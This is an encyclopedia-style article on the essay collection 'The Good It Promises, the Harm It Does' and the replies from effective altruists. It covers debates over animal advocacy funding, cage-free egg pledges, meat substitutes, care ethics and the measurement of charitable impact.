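# "The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does" and the replies from effective altruists

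## The book and the movement it criticises

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does: Critical Essays on Effective Altruism* is an essay collection published by Oxford University Press in 2023. Its editors, Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen, are philosophers who have written a good deal about animals. Effective altruism is both the project of finding and acting on the best ways to help others and the movement that grew up around it. The contributors think that this movement harms the causes its members want to help, especially animal advocacy. Their essays drew replies from effective altruists and from philosophers who criticise both sides.

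### Where effective altruism came from

Part of the idea behind effective altruism comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer asked readers to picture a toddler drowning in a shallow pond, whom anyone walking past ought to wade in and save. He argued that people who can relieve suffering in a distant country have the same obligation, because distance makes no moral difference.

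The movement came much later. Richard Pettigrew (2023), in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, dates its start to the mid-2000s and the first organisations that rated charities for donors, naming GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, dates it to around 2010, with two Oxford philosophers who gave the project its theory. The accounts are broadly compatible if people were already rating charities when the philosophers arrived. One of the two, William MacAskill, published *Doing Good Better* in 2015, the same year as Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*.

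Singer described the causes that effective altruists focus on most in a July 2024 debate with Crary, Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?* The oldest is global health and poverty. Between 700 and 800 million people live on less than $2.15 a day, and donors can pay for help such as mosquito nets against malaria or surgery to repair obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury that leaves women incontinent. Others work against factory farming. A third group tries to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, and worries about artificial intelligence in particular. Much of the interest in existential risk comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

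Animal Charity Evaluators, which began work in 2012, does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for health charities. Crary reports that it puts farm animals first because the food industry kills 3,400 of them for every dog or cat that shelters put down worldwide, yet groups that deal with industrial farming receive only a small fraction of donations to help animals.

By 2023 the movement had about 7,400 active members and $46 billion in pledges, according to estimates Pettigrew gives. Much of the money comes from a handful of very rich donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports both human and animal causes, was already recommending hundreds of millions of dollars in grants a year when Crary wrote in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried was another large funder, but his cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Pettigrew does not say whether the $46 billion still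 includes Bankman-Fried's fortune.

### How effective altruists compare charities

Cost-effectiveness is how much good a given sum of money does. According to Pettigrew, effective altruists expect £200,000 given to the right charity to prevent the deaths of fifty children. That is £4,000 per child, which a donor can compare with whatever else £4,000 would buy.

The evidence often comes from randomised controlled trials. Singer's example in the debate was a trial of mosquito nets. Researchers record infant deaths from malaria across a range of villages, hand out nets in a randomly chosen half of them, and later compare the two halves. They can also check how many people use the nets to catch fish. GiveWell's staff read the published studies and pool the results. Singer contrasted this with the PlayPump, a merry-go-round that pumped water while children played on it. Nobody had studied how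 long children would want to play. Once they lost interest, the women who fetched water had to push it round themselves.

Comparing a malaria programme with one for another disease requires a common unit. One unit health economists use is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year of life in perfect health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. Crary borrows an example from MacAskill, who used QALYs to ask whether it does more good to spare ten people AIDS or a hundred people severe arthritis.

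Many projects might fail. Effective altruists assess these by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Programme A is certain to save 10 lives: 1 × 10 = 10.

Programme B has a 2% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves none: (0.02 × 1,000) + (0.98 × 0) = 20.

B has twice the expected value of A, but a 98% chance of saving nobody. Singer told the debate's audience that effective altruists may well back an option like B, though some are more conservative about such risks than others.

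This way of choosing resembles consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it brings about the best outcome. Utilitarianism is the version of consequentialism that counts only well-being. Singer is a utilitarian, and the movement's early books lean the same way. But a person can be an effective altruist without being a utilitarian or any other kind of consequentialist, because effective altruists need only make a claim about the time and money they devote to helping, not about every act. Daniel Weltman, in his review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, says that there is reason to give to a charity that will help five people rather than to an otherwise equivalent one that will help one. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie or kill for the sake of good results can accept that.

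Pettigrew also thinks effective altruists don't have to care about everyone equally. Suppose a donor cares a hundred times as much about a neighbour as about a stranger in a malarial region. If the money could either give the neighbour a slightly nicer community centre or save the stranger's life, the stranger may still have the stronger claim, because the benefit to the stranger may be more than a hundred times as great. Crary knows that some effective altruists disown consequentialism. She leaves open whether they can, because her target is the consequentialist ideas that, in her view, shape the movement's institutions whatever individual members believe.

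### From Miami to Oxford University Press

In February 2020 the Brooks Institute for Animal Law and Policy held a meeting in Miami. According to Crary's talk *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020), the participants included managers of animal sanctuaries, directors of non-profits that want to end factory farming, vegan educators, people who ran anti-racist public health and food programmes, and some academics. Several activists said that donors who followed effective altruist principles had stopped funding them, or that fear of losing the money had pushed them into work at odds with their missions. One person proposed an edited volume, and another suggested that each of them write a letter, as if to an effective altruist, explaining what was wrong. Crary mentions the meeting again in a note to her 2021 article, but she does not name the organisations or give the sums in either place, so it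 is hard to tell how large the losses were.

Crary's own contribution to the book began as *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk to Oxford Public Philosophy on 11 June 2020 with the subtitle "Don't become an effective altruist". The choice of audience was pointed, since Oxford was home to several of the movement's research institutes. She criticised effective altruists for neglecting institutions and for supposing that they could judge value from a detached standpoint. Her conclusion was fairly guarded: effective altruism, as people currently conceived it, "might need to be given up". She was harsher in the version published a year later in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, where she called the movement "fatally flawed" and "a textbook case of moral corruption", while granting that many of its members were sincere. That article became chapter 16 of the book. By the time of her debate with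 Singer, Crary (2024) was saying outright in *Debate about Effective Altruism* that the movement's failures were so great that people should abandon it.

Meanwhile, the fall of FTX had given the critics a much larger audience. Crary (2023) describes MacAskill's connections to FTX. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when he advised him, then a student at MIT, to take up "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate more. MacAskill also advised FTX's charitable Future Fund, which had committed $14 million to his main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he was also an adviser. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

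The editors responded on their publisher's blog in December 2022. Gruen wrote in *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism* that a run of "catastrophic financial hustles" in cryptocurrency had begun to expose the movement's dangers. The book had been planned almost three years earlier, and its authors had come to their complaints through animal advocacy. It was published in 2023.

### The essays

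The book has a foreword by Amia Srinivasan, a political philosopher at Oxford, followed by seventeen chapters and a coda in which the editors criticise longtermism. In Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, a forum of three reviews, the philosopher Dan Boscov-Ellen describes the contributors as a mixture of activists, lawyers, philosophers, farmers, theologians and biologists.

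Weltman counts eleven chapters that centre on animal ethics. Seven of these deal with nothing else:

- Andrew deCoriolis and four co-authors accuse effective altruists of colluding with factory farming.
- Michael D. Wise writes about the history of American wildlife conservation.
- Elan Abrell and Michele Simon, in separate chapters, doubt the promise of alternative proteins, the plant-based and cultivated substitutes for meat, eggs and dairy.
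- Krista Hiddema tells the story of Esther, a pig who became a companion animal.
- Kathy Stevens and Rachel McCrystal write about life at farm sanctuaries.

Four more chapters use animal advocacy to make a wider point. Brenda Sanders, a food justice activist, writes about Black communities in the United States, Simone de Lima about Brazil, and Christopher Sebastian about racism. David L. Clough offers a Christian critique.

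The other six chapters range more widely. Matthew C. Halteman asks effective altruists to spread their support more broadly, including to Black vegans, universities and religious communities. pattrice jones goes quickly through a long list of objections. Adams argues from care ethics, a family of feminist moral views that start from attention to particular others and one's relationships with them. John Sanbonmatsu criticises capitalism, and Gruen discusses the choice between reform and revolution. As Weltman notes, the chapters hardly ever refer to one another, and they can be read in any order. Pettigrew minds this more than Weltman does. He says the editors let each author write about whatever worried them most, so the same objections keep recurring but are treated only briefly.

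The book says very little about the oldest part of the movement, aid to people alive today. Weltman finds no discussion of it and remarks that readers could conclude that critics have no quarrel with it. This slightly overstates the gap, because Crary's chapter discusses QALYs and mentions GiveWell, and Sanbonmatsu blames capitalism for the ill health of the global poor. Still, no contributor examines a malaria charity in the way that Simon examines meat substitutes. Pettigrew sees the same gap, but he thinks that nearly all of the book's objections apply as much to the movement's work for people as to its work for animals, if they apply to either.

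In the abstract of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Gruen and Crary (2023) state the book's thesis that the answers effective altruists give "support some of the very social structures that cause suffering" and so undermine the attempt to do the most good. In the introduction, the editors write that many liberation movements insist on "starting with the voices of the oppressed", whereas effective altruists approach social problems from the top down. They also call effective altruism "an ideology in the insidious sense", meaning a set of beliefs and practices that hides the injustices of capitalist societies.

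The dispute mixes several different claims. Whether a charity's campaign for cage-free eggs spares hens any suffering is a question of evidence, but whether a sanctuary that looks after one pig achieves something that can't be measured by counting animals depends on what is good. A movement might also fund charities that work by anyone's standard and still damage the society around it, for instance by leaving other activists short of money.

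### The people who reply

Singer helped to found the movement. The legal scholar Gary Francione, another of the Oxford Public Philosophy reviewers, notes that Singer sits on the advisory board of Animal Charity Evaluators and gives money to charities that it recommends. Singer gave his basic answer before the book appeared, in a reply to earlier critics in the *Boston Review*. He said that evidence for a better strategy could not refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would then adopt that strategy. In the 2024 debate, Crary took care to say that she respected Singer and distinguished him from the movement.

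Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who writes about consequentialist ethics, defends effective altruism without much qualification. His *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (Chappell 2023) is subtitled "Critical Essays that demonstrate the need for Effective Altruism". During the debate, he also asked Crary whether she worried that her advocacy might make people try less hard to give effectively. She replied that she could not answer the question as he had put it, because she objected that the movement defines reason, evidence and effectiveness too narrowly.

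Weltman, who teaches at Ashoka University in India, wrote his review for teachers choosing course readings. He considers many of the book's objections important but complains that most of the authors barely engage with what effective altruists have written. He describes longtermism as the part of effective altruism most open to objection in practice.

Pettigrew reviewed the book in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, in September 2023. He says he wants to persuade each side that the other has something to offer, and he ends with a declaration of interest. He read about charity evaluators in the mid-2000s and has since given part of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends, though he has never taken part in the effective altruism community. When the movement turned towards longtermism, he kept giving to his original charities and wrote an argument against the change. That argument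 led to an invitation to spend a month at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which is partly funded by effective altruist charities.

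## Which animal advocacy works, and who decides

According to Chappell's review, funders who follow effective altruism have concentrated on two ways of helping farmed animals. One is the corporate campaign, in which advocates press a supermarket, hotel chain or food manufacturer to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. This is a welfare reform, a change that makes farmed animals' lives less bad without ending their use. The other is investment in alternative proteins, in the hope that people will eat fewer animals once the substitutes are good and cheap. Most of the book's contributors prefer grassroots activism.

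### Cage-free eggs in India

Chapter 4, by deCoriolis and his co-authors, makes the most specific case against a campaign. In India, factory farms have not yet taken over completely, and some hens still roam freely all their lives. They say there is only "a minor difference between the cage-free egg and the standard factory-farmed egg", but a huge difference between both of these and the traditional egg. Indian shoppers can't see this because the animal groups they trust point them to the cage-free egg, which also comes from a factory farm.

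Campaigners would dispute the word "minor". *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, a petition page from The Humane League, one of the main campaigning groups, describes hens who each have less space than a sheet of paper and can't walk or spread their wings. But the Indian argument holds even if leaving a cage matters a great deal to a hen, because it depends on which egg the cage-free one replaces. Hens gain if a hotel switches from caged eggs, but they lose if a household switches from traditional eggs to a cage-free brand. Campaigns aimed at multinationals probably cause more of the first kind of switch, since large companies tend to buy from industrial farms. A survey asking Indian buyers of cage-free eggs what they used to buy would help settle which switch is more common.

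Chappell calls this by far the most constructive chapter in the book. He says it is important to find and take into account evidence that a strategy fails or backfires in a particular place.

### Substitutes for meat

Sanders and de Lima doubt that substitutes can reach the people they work with. As Pettigrew summarises their chapters, plant-based meat costs too much for many people in low-income communities of colour in the United States and for many Brazilians outside the cities. They also often live in food deserts, far from any supermarket that would stock it. This is an objection to relying on substitutes everywhere, since they might still replace a lot of meat in richer places.

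Abrell and Simon, in chapters 10 and 11, question whether substitutes replace meat at all. Wyatt Radzin, a student reviewer in the Oxford Public Philosophy forum, sets out the reasoning. People may buy a new plant-based burger instead of lentils or a bean burger, in which case its sales can grow without anyone eating less meat. Meat companies also make many of the substitutes, and the income may help keep their meat business going.

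Radzin adds the problem of the "veto vote". Suppose a family with one vegetarian child used to eat at a pasta restaurant, where most of them ordered something without meat. Once a burger chain offers a plant-based burger, the child no longer has a reason to veto it, and everyone else orders beef. The chain has sold one more plant-based meal and several more beef ones. Other customers would have come to the chain anyway and now order the plant-based burger instead of beef, so total beef sales could rise or fall. A chain could find out by adding the plant-based burger in a random half of its branches and comparing how much beef each half sells, which counting plant-based burgers alone would not show. Some advocates inside the movement concede that years of large investments in substitutes have had little visible effect on animals so far.

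De Lima also asks how a more varied product range can be a success for animals when the companies selling it help, through their caucus in Brazil's Congress, to dismantle environmental and animal protection laws. She objects to vegan certification for a Unilever product as well. Chappell replies that a vegan product is vegan whoever makes it. He accepts that working with agribusiness could do more harm than good, but says the authors mostly speculate that it does. De Lima does identify one way it could, if profits from plant-based food pay for lobbying, but nobody in the exchange estimates how much lobbying they would fund.

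### Local knowledge and other proposals

Sanders wants funders to support vegan outreach by Black activists in Black communities. Halteman makes a similar proposal that also covers universities and religious communities. In comments under Chappell's review, he explained that people often resist arguments they feel threaten their identity, so he wants places where vegan food is normal before anyone has to hear the argument for veganism. For example, a donor could fund a university centre that connects existing courses, student clubs and research on food. His models include the Afro-Vegan Society and CreatureKind, a Christian group whose board he sits on.

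Another reader pointed out that many students might have become vegan anyway, and that the same money could achieve more in religious or Black communities, which funders have neglected. This argument is standard in effective altruism, and it supports part of what the book asks for.

Sanders also says that only people who know how activism works in Black communities can tell whether it is effective there, and that refusing to fund a Black activist's work in those communities is racist. Weltman notes that she doesn't say how effective she thinks her own outreach is, so he can't tell whether she disagrees with effective altruists about the facts or about the goal. He has the same trouble with the chapters on substitutes and on individual sanctuary animals. Studies of outcomes could prove Sanders right if she thinks her outreach persuades more people per dollar, but they couldn't settle the argument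 if she thinks Black communities have a claim on the money whatever the results.

Pettigrew takes a middle position. He agrees that members of a community often know what will and won't work there, and the food deserts are a good example. But he finds it implausible that this knowledge reduces the need for evidence of effectiveness, because the causes of social change are hard to see even for people who live with the results. Residents can know that no shop in their neighbourhood sells plant-based burgers without knowing how many people will still be vegan a year after a cooking class.

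Funders could use both kinds of knowledge, but the order in which they make decisions can make this harder. In an older guide, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) advised donors to "start with the focus, not the group". A funder who does this chooses the problem before hearing from any local organisation. Animal Charity Evaluators has accepted part of the criticism, saying in an older statement that animal advocacy has a reputation as a movement for wealthy white people and needs to reach far more of the population.

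Chappell also thinks it is an open question when funders should back their best bet and when they should spread their money. If each extra dollar did the same amount of good, giving everything to the best bet would maximise expected value. But the tenth million given to a campaign may do less good than the first million given to a neglected one. The funder's estimates might also share a bias, such as one towards results that are easy to count.

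### The $144 million inference

On page 187 of the book, a contributor observes that people ate more animal products during a period when effective altruist funders gave over $144 million to animal causes. The contributor says this "demonstrates that EA is not effective at achieving its purported goal of saving animals".

A rise in consumption doesn't show that the campaigns failed, because it might have risen more without them. If consumption rose from 100 to 110 with the campaigns but would have risen to 115 without them, the campaigns reduced it by 5.

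Observed change: 110 − 100 = +10.

Effect of the campaigns: 110 − 115 = −5.

Suppose consumption rose from 100 to 110 during the campaigns. If it would have reached 115 without them, they cut consumption by 5. If it would have reached only 108, they made things worse by 2. We can't tell from the rise alone which case is true. Chappell points out that a campaign can slow an increase. He adds that cage-free campaigns aim to improve hens' lives, not to reduce the number of eggs people eat, and that investment in substitutes is supposed to produce results later.

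The critics can fairly reply that funders should then show that consumption would otherwise have been higher. One way is to compare similar regions with and without campaigns. Suppose consumption rose from 100 to 110 in the region with campaigns and from 100 to 115 in the other. If both had been following the same trend before, this suggests that the campaigns kept consumption 5 lower than it would have been. Campaigners could get better evidence by randomly choosing half of a list of companies to approach first and seeing whether that half makes and keeps more promises.

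### What happened to the pledges

Bollard and Buckland (2025) reported in *Crunch time for cage-free*, an Open Philanthropy newsletter, that over 2,700 companies had made cage-free pledges, most of them due in 2025. In August of that year, Sarfas (2025) reported for the Humane League that companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The 92% figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for cage-free eggs. It leaves out the pledges due in 2025 and gives small and large companies equal weight.

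Compliance is lower by stricter counts. EggTrack, a survey by the charity Compassion in World Farming, found that 31 of 49 British companies had gone cage-free for all their eggs, including liquid egg and egg used as an ingredient, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. The American grocery chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. This matters because supermarkets sell more than half of American eggs.

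The change for hens is still large in some countries. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* puts the cage-free share of American laying hens at 45.7% in August 2025. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) puts it at 48% by May 2026, up from 10% a decade earlier. In the *EA organisation updates thread April 2026* (2026), a campaign group reported that the share of hens outside cages in Poland rose from 13% to 39% in ten years.

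Progress in Asia, where campaigners estimate that about 60% of the world's caged hens live, has been much slower. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, compares companies' own figures:

| Company | Europe or North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| IHG (hotels meeting the commitment, 2025) | 99.2% in the US | 0% in Greater China |
| Marriott (egg spending at managed hotels, 2025) | 90.84% in the US | 59.13% in Greater China |
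| Unilever (cage-free eggs) | 100% in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) |

The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever, among other companies, in August 2025, but Unilever has since said it will drop its goal of using only cage-free eggs worldwide. According to *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy* (Uehara-Cavalier, 2026), cage-free eggs still have only 1.12% of the Japanese market, although sales in Greater Tokyo have roughly doubled in four years.

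None of these figures isolates the effect of the campaigns. *Tactics In Practice*, by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, warns that a rise in pledges after corporate outreach doesn't prove that the outreach caused it. The European Union banned the older battery cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones, and about ten American states restrict cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. These laws moved some of the 38 hens in every hundred out of cages. But advocates also campaign for such laws, and a company that has already changed its suppliers has less reason to fight them.

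Egg imports may undo some of the gain. Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026) found that the value of eggs and egg products imported into the EU rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, and that about nine in ten came from caged hens. At least nine million caged hens supply these imports. Higher egg prices could explain part of the rise in value. The European Commission was due to propose new rules for laying hens by the end of 2026, and Animal Policy International wants them to cover imports of whole and processed eggs.

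The American and Polish figures are good evidence that reform achieves something for hens, but the Asian figures give equally good reason to doubt that a global pledge will have the same effect everywhere. That doubt is close to the warning in chapter 4.

### Francione's objection to both sides

Francione would not be satisfied even if every company kept its promise. In his review for the Oxford Public Philosophy forum, he says that most of the contributors make the same basic mistake as their opponents, which he calls "new welfarism". New welfarists may want to end the use of animals, but they campaign to make it more humane.

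Francione argues that because the law treats animals as property and protecting them costs their owners money, owners and lawmakers will protect them only as far as it is economically efficient. Welfare standards will therefore stay low, while each reform reassures people that there is an acceptable way to use animals. He concludes that animals need a right not to be property, and that advocates should present veganism as the least that people owe animals. He agrees with the contributors that big animal charities have problems with racism and sexism, but he thinks that moving grants from one group of reformers to another would not address the main problem.

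Some recent evidence fits his prediction. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and says that elsewhere it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability" of them. The American figures fit less well, since producers there have rebuilt much of their industry. Francione also points out that people use more animals than ever after some 200 years of welfare laws. This argument has the same weakness as the $144 million inference, because nobody knows how many animals people would be using without those laws, or how badly they would treat them.

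Francione proposes vegan education by volunteers, at market stalls for example, which needs very little money. If the world's estimated 90 million vegans each persuaded one person a year, and the new vegans did the same, the number would double annually and pass the world's population in about seven years. He grants that this is unlikely. His moral claim doesn't depend on this growth, because he thinks using animals is unjust however well a reform works.

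### Complaints from groups that lose money

Chappell argues that the book's complaints deserve little weight because any change in who gets money leaves somebody worse off. Even if effective altruists were right about everything, they would move grants away from less effective groups, and those groups would object. He compares the book to Frédéric Bastiat's satirical petition in which candlemakers ask the government to block out the sun because it undercuts their trade. He wants a comparison of the losses to activists with the gains to animals, and he says the book never tries to make one.

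As a made-up example, suppose a reader thinks funders are equally likely to have chosen well or badly. Suppose also that groups that lose grants would complain 90% of the time if the funders had chosen well, and 95% of the time if they had chosen badly. After hearing complaints, the reader should put the chance that the funders chose badly at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, barely higher than the original 50%.

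So complaints alone prove little, but they may still be true. A group that has lost its grant may also be the first to notice that a campaign is failing. Its claims about egg buyers in India or shops in rural Brazil can be checked, whatever its motives for making them. Chappell himself treats chapter 4 this way. Groups that receive grants have a reason to report success, so their claims call for the same caution. Most of the cage-free figures above come from campaigners or their funders.

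Chappell also misread one of the complaints. His review originally quoted a line from Halteman's chapter as an example of moralising without argument. The line said it was "morally ill-advised" to put tens of millions of dollars into technological long shots while neglecting injustice. Halteman replied that the sentence begins "One might object that". The sentence before it also said that a reasonable person could want to fund some long shots too. Chappell apologised for not checking and withdrew the criticism. When Halteman pointed out that the review still attributed the view to him, Chappell deleted the passage.

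Another commenter thought the first reading had some basis, because Halteman goes on to defend the objection for several paragraphs without the "one might". Halteman admitted he was a little confused himself about what the essay was doing. He said he hoped effective altruists and grassroots groups could benefit each other, and he praised the Good Food Institute, the target of much of chapter 11.

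### Srinivasan's test

In her foreword, Srinivasan says that critics should look beyond what movements say about themselves to their effects in the world, including "which people they empower and which they silence". A funder could pick charities that all help animals and still fail this test if its money gave a few large organisations control over what counts as good advocacy. Srinivasan also says that effective altruists tend to treat older movements, such as those for workers' or Indigenous people's rights, as failures that offer lessons. That view is hard to accept for anyone who thinks those movements achieved a great deal.

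Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, accepts that true principles could have bad effects, but says there should be a high bar for discouraging people from acting on them. He argues that criticism can have bad effects too, because attacks on effective giving may provide "moral cover" for people who would rather not give. At about $5,000 for each child's life saved, he argues, someone who talks a donor out of giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities is causally responsible for about ten deaths a year. He concludes that political opponents of effective altruism "have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children".

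This is a fair use of Srinivasan's test, since critics have effects too. But Chappell gives no evidence of how many donors have stopped giving because of the critics, so his conclusion has the same gap as the $144 million inference. His arithmetic also concerns charities that save children, while the book is mostly about charities for animals. A donor who reads chapter 4 and moves money from an egg campaign to another animal group has not taken anything from a malaria programme. The argument is stronger against Crary's call to abandon the whole movement, because a reader who followed it could stop giving to both kinds of charity.

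## Care, justice and whether good can be ranked impartially

Better evidence about egg campaigns would not settle part of the dispute, because some contributors think it can be right to spend a great deal on one animal even when the same money would help many more elsewhere.

### Esther, Fred and Singer's mother

Diagnosing breast cancer in Esther, a companion pig, cost $600,000, and Hiddema thinks the money was well spent. McCrystal writes about Fred, a goat who escaped and freed other animals. Caring for him for life at Woodstock Sanctuary would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, but she says she "would have done it in a second" if he could have come. At Chappell's figure of about $5,000 to save a child's life, Esther's diagnosis cost as much as saving about 120 children.

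Weltman finds that both chapters waver over such comparisons, sometimes arguing that supporting animals like Esther and Fred is more effective than effective altruists realise, and sometimes suggesting that effectiveness shouldn't decide the matter. The editors are clearer in objecting that effective altruist funders treat care at sanctuaries as a mere means, paying for it only if it brings some further benefit, such as visitors who go on to support other animal charities. Chappell replies that the editors seem to think animal charities exist to make their employees "feel seen". That is unfair, since the goat benefits too, but he is right that spending the money on one goat leaves other animals without help.

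Adams gives the example of Singer, who paid for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. When an interviewer asked in 1999 how this fitted his views, he said it was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". Adams thinks Singer was right to pay but wrong to disown his reason, which was that he cared about his mother and had a responsibility to help her.

Pettigrew watched his grandmother spend ten years in a nursing home and doesn't belittle what better care can do. He puts the average price of care in Britain at £800 a week.

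Five years of care: £800 × 52 × 5 = £208,000, or roughly £200,000.

That is the sum effective altruists expect to prevent the deaths of fifty children.

Singer could love his mother far more than any stranger and still find this troubling. Suppose five years of better care does her a tenth as much good as a child gets from not dying of malaria, and he gives her interests 100 times the weight of a stranger's. Her care then counts for 0.1 × 100 = 10, against 50 for the children. He would need a weight above 500 for her care to count for more. As with the neighbour's community centre, a great good with a small weight can outweigh a small good with a larger one. The calculation doesn't settle what the right weight is, though, and Pettigrew allows that Singer's choice was perhaps permissible.

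jones thinks that effective altruism encourages a "calculating dispassion that can lead to callousness", and Adams describes Singer as trying to take the view from nowhere. Pettigrew's experience is the opposite. The effective altruists he knows feel more dismay than most people do at the suffering of strangers, and he calls this the view from everywhere. He adds that they often meet a standard description of care ethics, which asks for sympathy, attention to concrete particulars and action meant to serve someone's interests. The fit is rather loose. A trial that counts deaths across villages doesn't attend to anyone in particular, and care ethicists also give weight to relationships that already exist.

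Bernard Williams raised a related objection to utilitarianism in 1973. On the reading Pettigrew follows, a utilitarian can't commit to anything except utilitarianism, and so can't promise to look after a parent whatever happens. Pettigrew wouldn't mind if his family would choose to save fifty lives over helping him, as long as they rarely faced the choice. But people in rich countries face it all the time, because their money can do so much elsewhere. He thinks this may be a problem for utilitarianism, but that care ethics does no better, because rich people who look after those close to them, who are mostly rich as well, perpetuate inequality.

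McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, gives a different reply to Williams. He argues that if people's projects and attachments excuse them from saving a stranger, the same attachments should excuse them from the duty not to kill one. But most people think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, so attachments could excuse someone from the duty to save without excusing them from the duty not to kill.

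Care ethics still explains why Singer owed his mother something he didn't owe other people with Alzheimer's, and why the people who took in Esther the pig should pay for her treatment. It is much less help to a donor who has no relationship with Esther or any caged hen, because partiality gives that donor no reason to prefer Esther to the hens.

### Crary's argument

Crary goes further than Adams, because she thinks the comparison between Esther and the children may make no sense in the first place. The open-access article that became chapter 16 combines two critiques. Economists and political theorists developed the institutional critique:

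1. Effective altruists' methods are best at detecting the short-term effects of single actions.
2. Social structures cause much of the suffering that effective altruists want to relieve, and changing those structures takes coordinated action.
3. Effective altruists therefore undervalue such action, and may help the structures to last.

The philosophical critique concerns value itself:

4. Values are a real part of the world, but only people with a developed sensibility can recognise them. Nobody can do so from a detached standpoint.
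5. To act rightly is to respond justly to the circumstances. Sometimes that means helping people, and sometimes it means pursuing another end, such as giving them what one owes them.
6. When it is right to pursue another end, the result is not morally worse because somebody got less help.
7. So no single scale ranks actions by how much good they do, and "most good" has no clear sense.

Crary then puts the two together:

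8. Nobody can understand social life without making value judgements.
9. Social movements try to change a society's norms, and their results don't follow merely causal laws.
10. So effective altruists can't assess a movement by measuring its effects.

Crary's evidence for the institutional critique comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine groups one of its two highest ratings for 2019. At least eight of them worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought welfare reforms. The evaluator said it was more confident about the short-term effects of reforms than about the long-term effects of trying to change the system. Crary sees this as measurability bias, a preference for projects whose results are easy to measure. It could also be caution about weak evidence.

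McMahan argues that criticising individual aid for not trying to change institutions is like condemning a doctor for treating war victims instead of working to end the causes of war. He thinks some people should do each job. But he finds certain economists' criticisms "quite forceful", especially the claim that aid can help dictators stay in power by providing what their governments should provide. Singer raised a similar concern in the 2024 debate when Chappell asked what kept him up at night. He cited the economist Angus Deaton's argument that aid lets governments avoid their responsibilities, but said he would want very strong evidence before stopping aid.

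The philosophical critique draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who were at Oxford during and after the Second World War. Crary borrows the sixth step from Foot, who wrote in 1985 that we find the end of helping others within morality, "forming part of it, not standing outside it". Suppose an employer owes a worker £4,000 in wages, and the same sum would save a child from malaria. Many people who reject consequentialism would say the employer must pay the worker even though the outcome is worse. The child's death is terrible for the child, but on Foot's view, if justice requires paying the worker, there is no further moral standard by which the outcome is worse.

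Crary does allow talk of better and worse states of affairs when the situation calls for helping others. This is a large concession, because a donor who wants to help and owes nothing to either of two malaria charities can apparently prefer the one that saves five children to the one that saves one. Her argument is stronger when the options serve different ends, as bed nets and a campaign for women's property rights do.

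Effective altruists usually answer the institutional critique by saying that they can count systemic change too, using history and political theory where trials are impossible. Crary accepts that this is partly right, but someone still has to say what the change was and how good it was. In the debate with Singer, she mentioned women who campaign against laws that take away their family's property after a divorce or a husband's death. An evaluator could count how many women kept their homes and how much money they had. Crary would say that the evaluator also needs a sense of justice to see what the campaign achieved. In her view, effective altruists give up this sense when they try to judge from no particular point of view, and more data wouldn't restore it.

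The ninth step is the weakest. A campaign full of moral meaning still either causes a law to change or doesn't. Crary makes such causal claims herself. She grants that welfare reforms can lessen animals' pain, and says they might hasten the end of factory farming or help it continue. She could answer that people with an engaged understanding of politics may make such judgements. But that would concede that someone can assess movements' effects, and the disagreement would be about who can.

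It is also unclear what should happen when two people with developed sensibilities disagree. Crary warns that a detached standpoint encourages people to read their favourite moral position into it. Chappell makes the same accusation against Crary, joking that her sensibility perceives that funders "should give her friends more money".

### Chappell's dilemma

In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell argues that anyone trying to do the most good has reason to correct for measurability bias wherever it does harm. He says that any kind of evidence can count. Someone who thinks civil rights activism vastly improved society can use that history to argue that similar activism has a high expected value today. He then offers critics a dilemma:

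- If their total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than safer options, effective altruist principles already endorse it.
- If their evidence doesn't suggest this, they have no basis for thinking it the better option.

In neither case, he concludes, do they have a coherent objection to the principles.

For example, suppose £4 million spent on malaria nets would save 1,000 lives. The same sum could pay for a political campaign that would save 100,000 lives if it succeeded and none if it failed. The campaign has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 1%. A critic who thinks the chance is 2% can defend the campaign in effective altruist terms, but one who thinks it is 0.5% should admit that the nets are the better bet.

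This answers the first three steps of Crary's argument fairly well, but it doesn't address reasonable disagreement about probabilities. Pettigrew doubts that a body of evidence always fixes one precise probability, and he thinks reformers and revolutionaries can both be rational. If so, an activist who gives a campaign a 2% chance of success and a funder who gives it 0.5% may both be reasonable, yet the campaign gets no money because funding depends on the funder's estimate.

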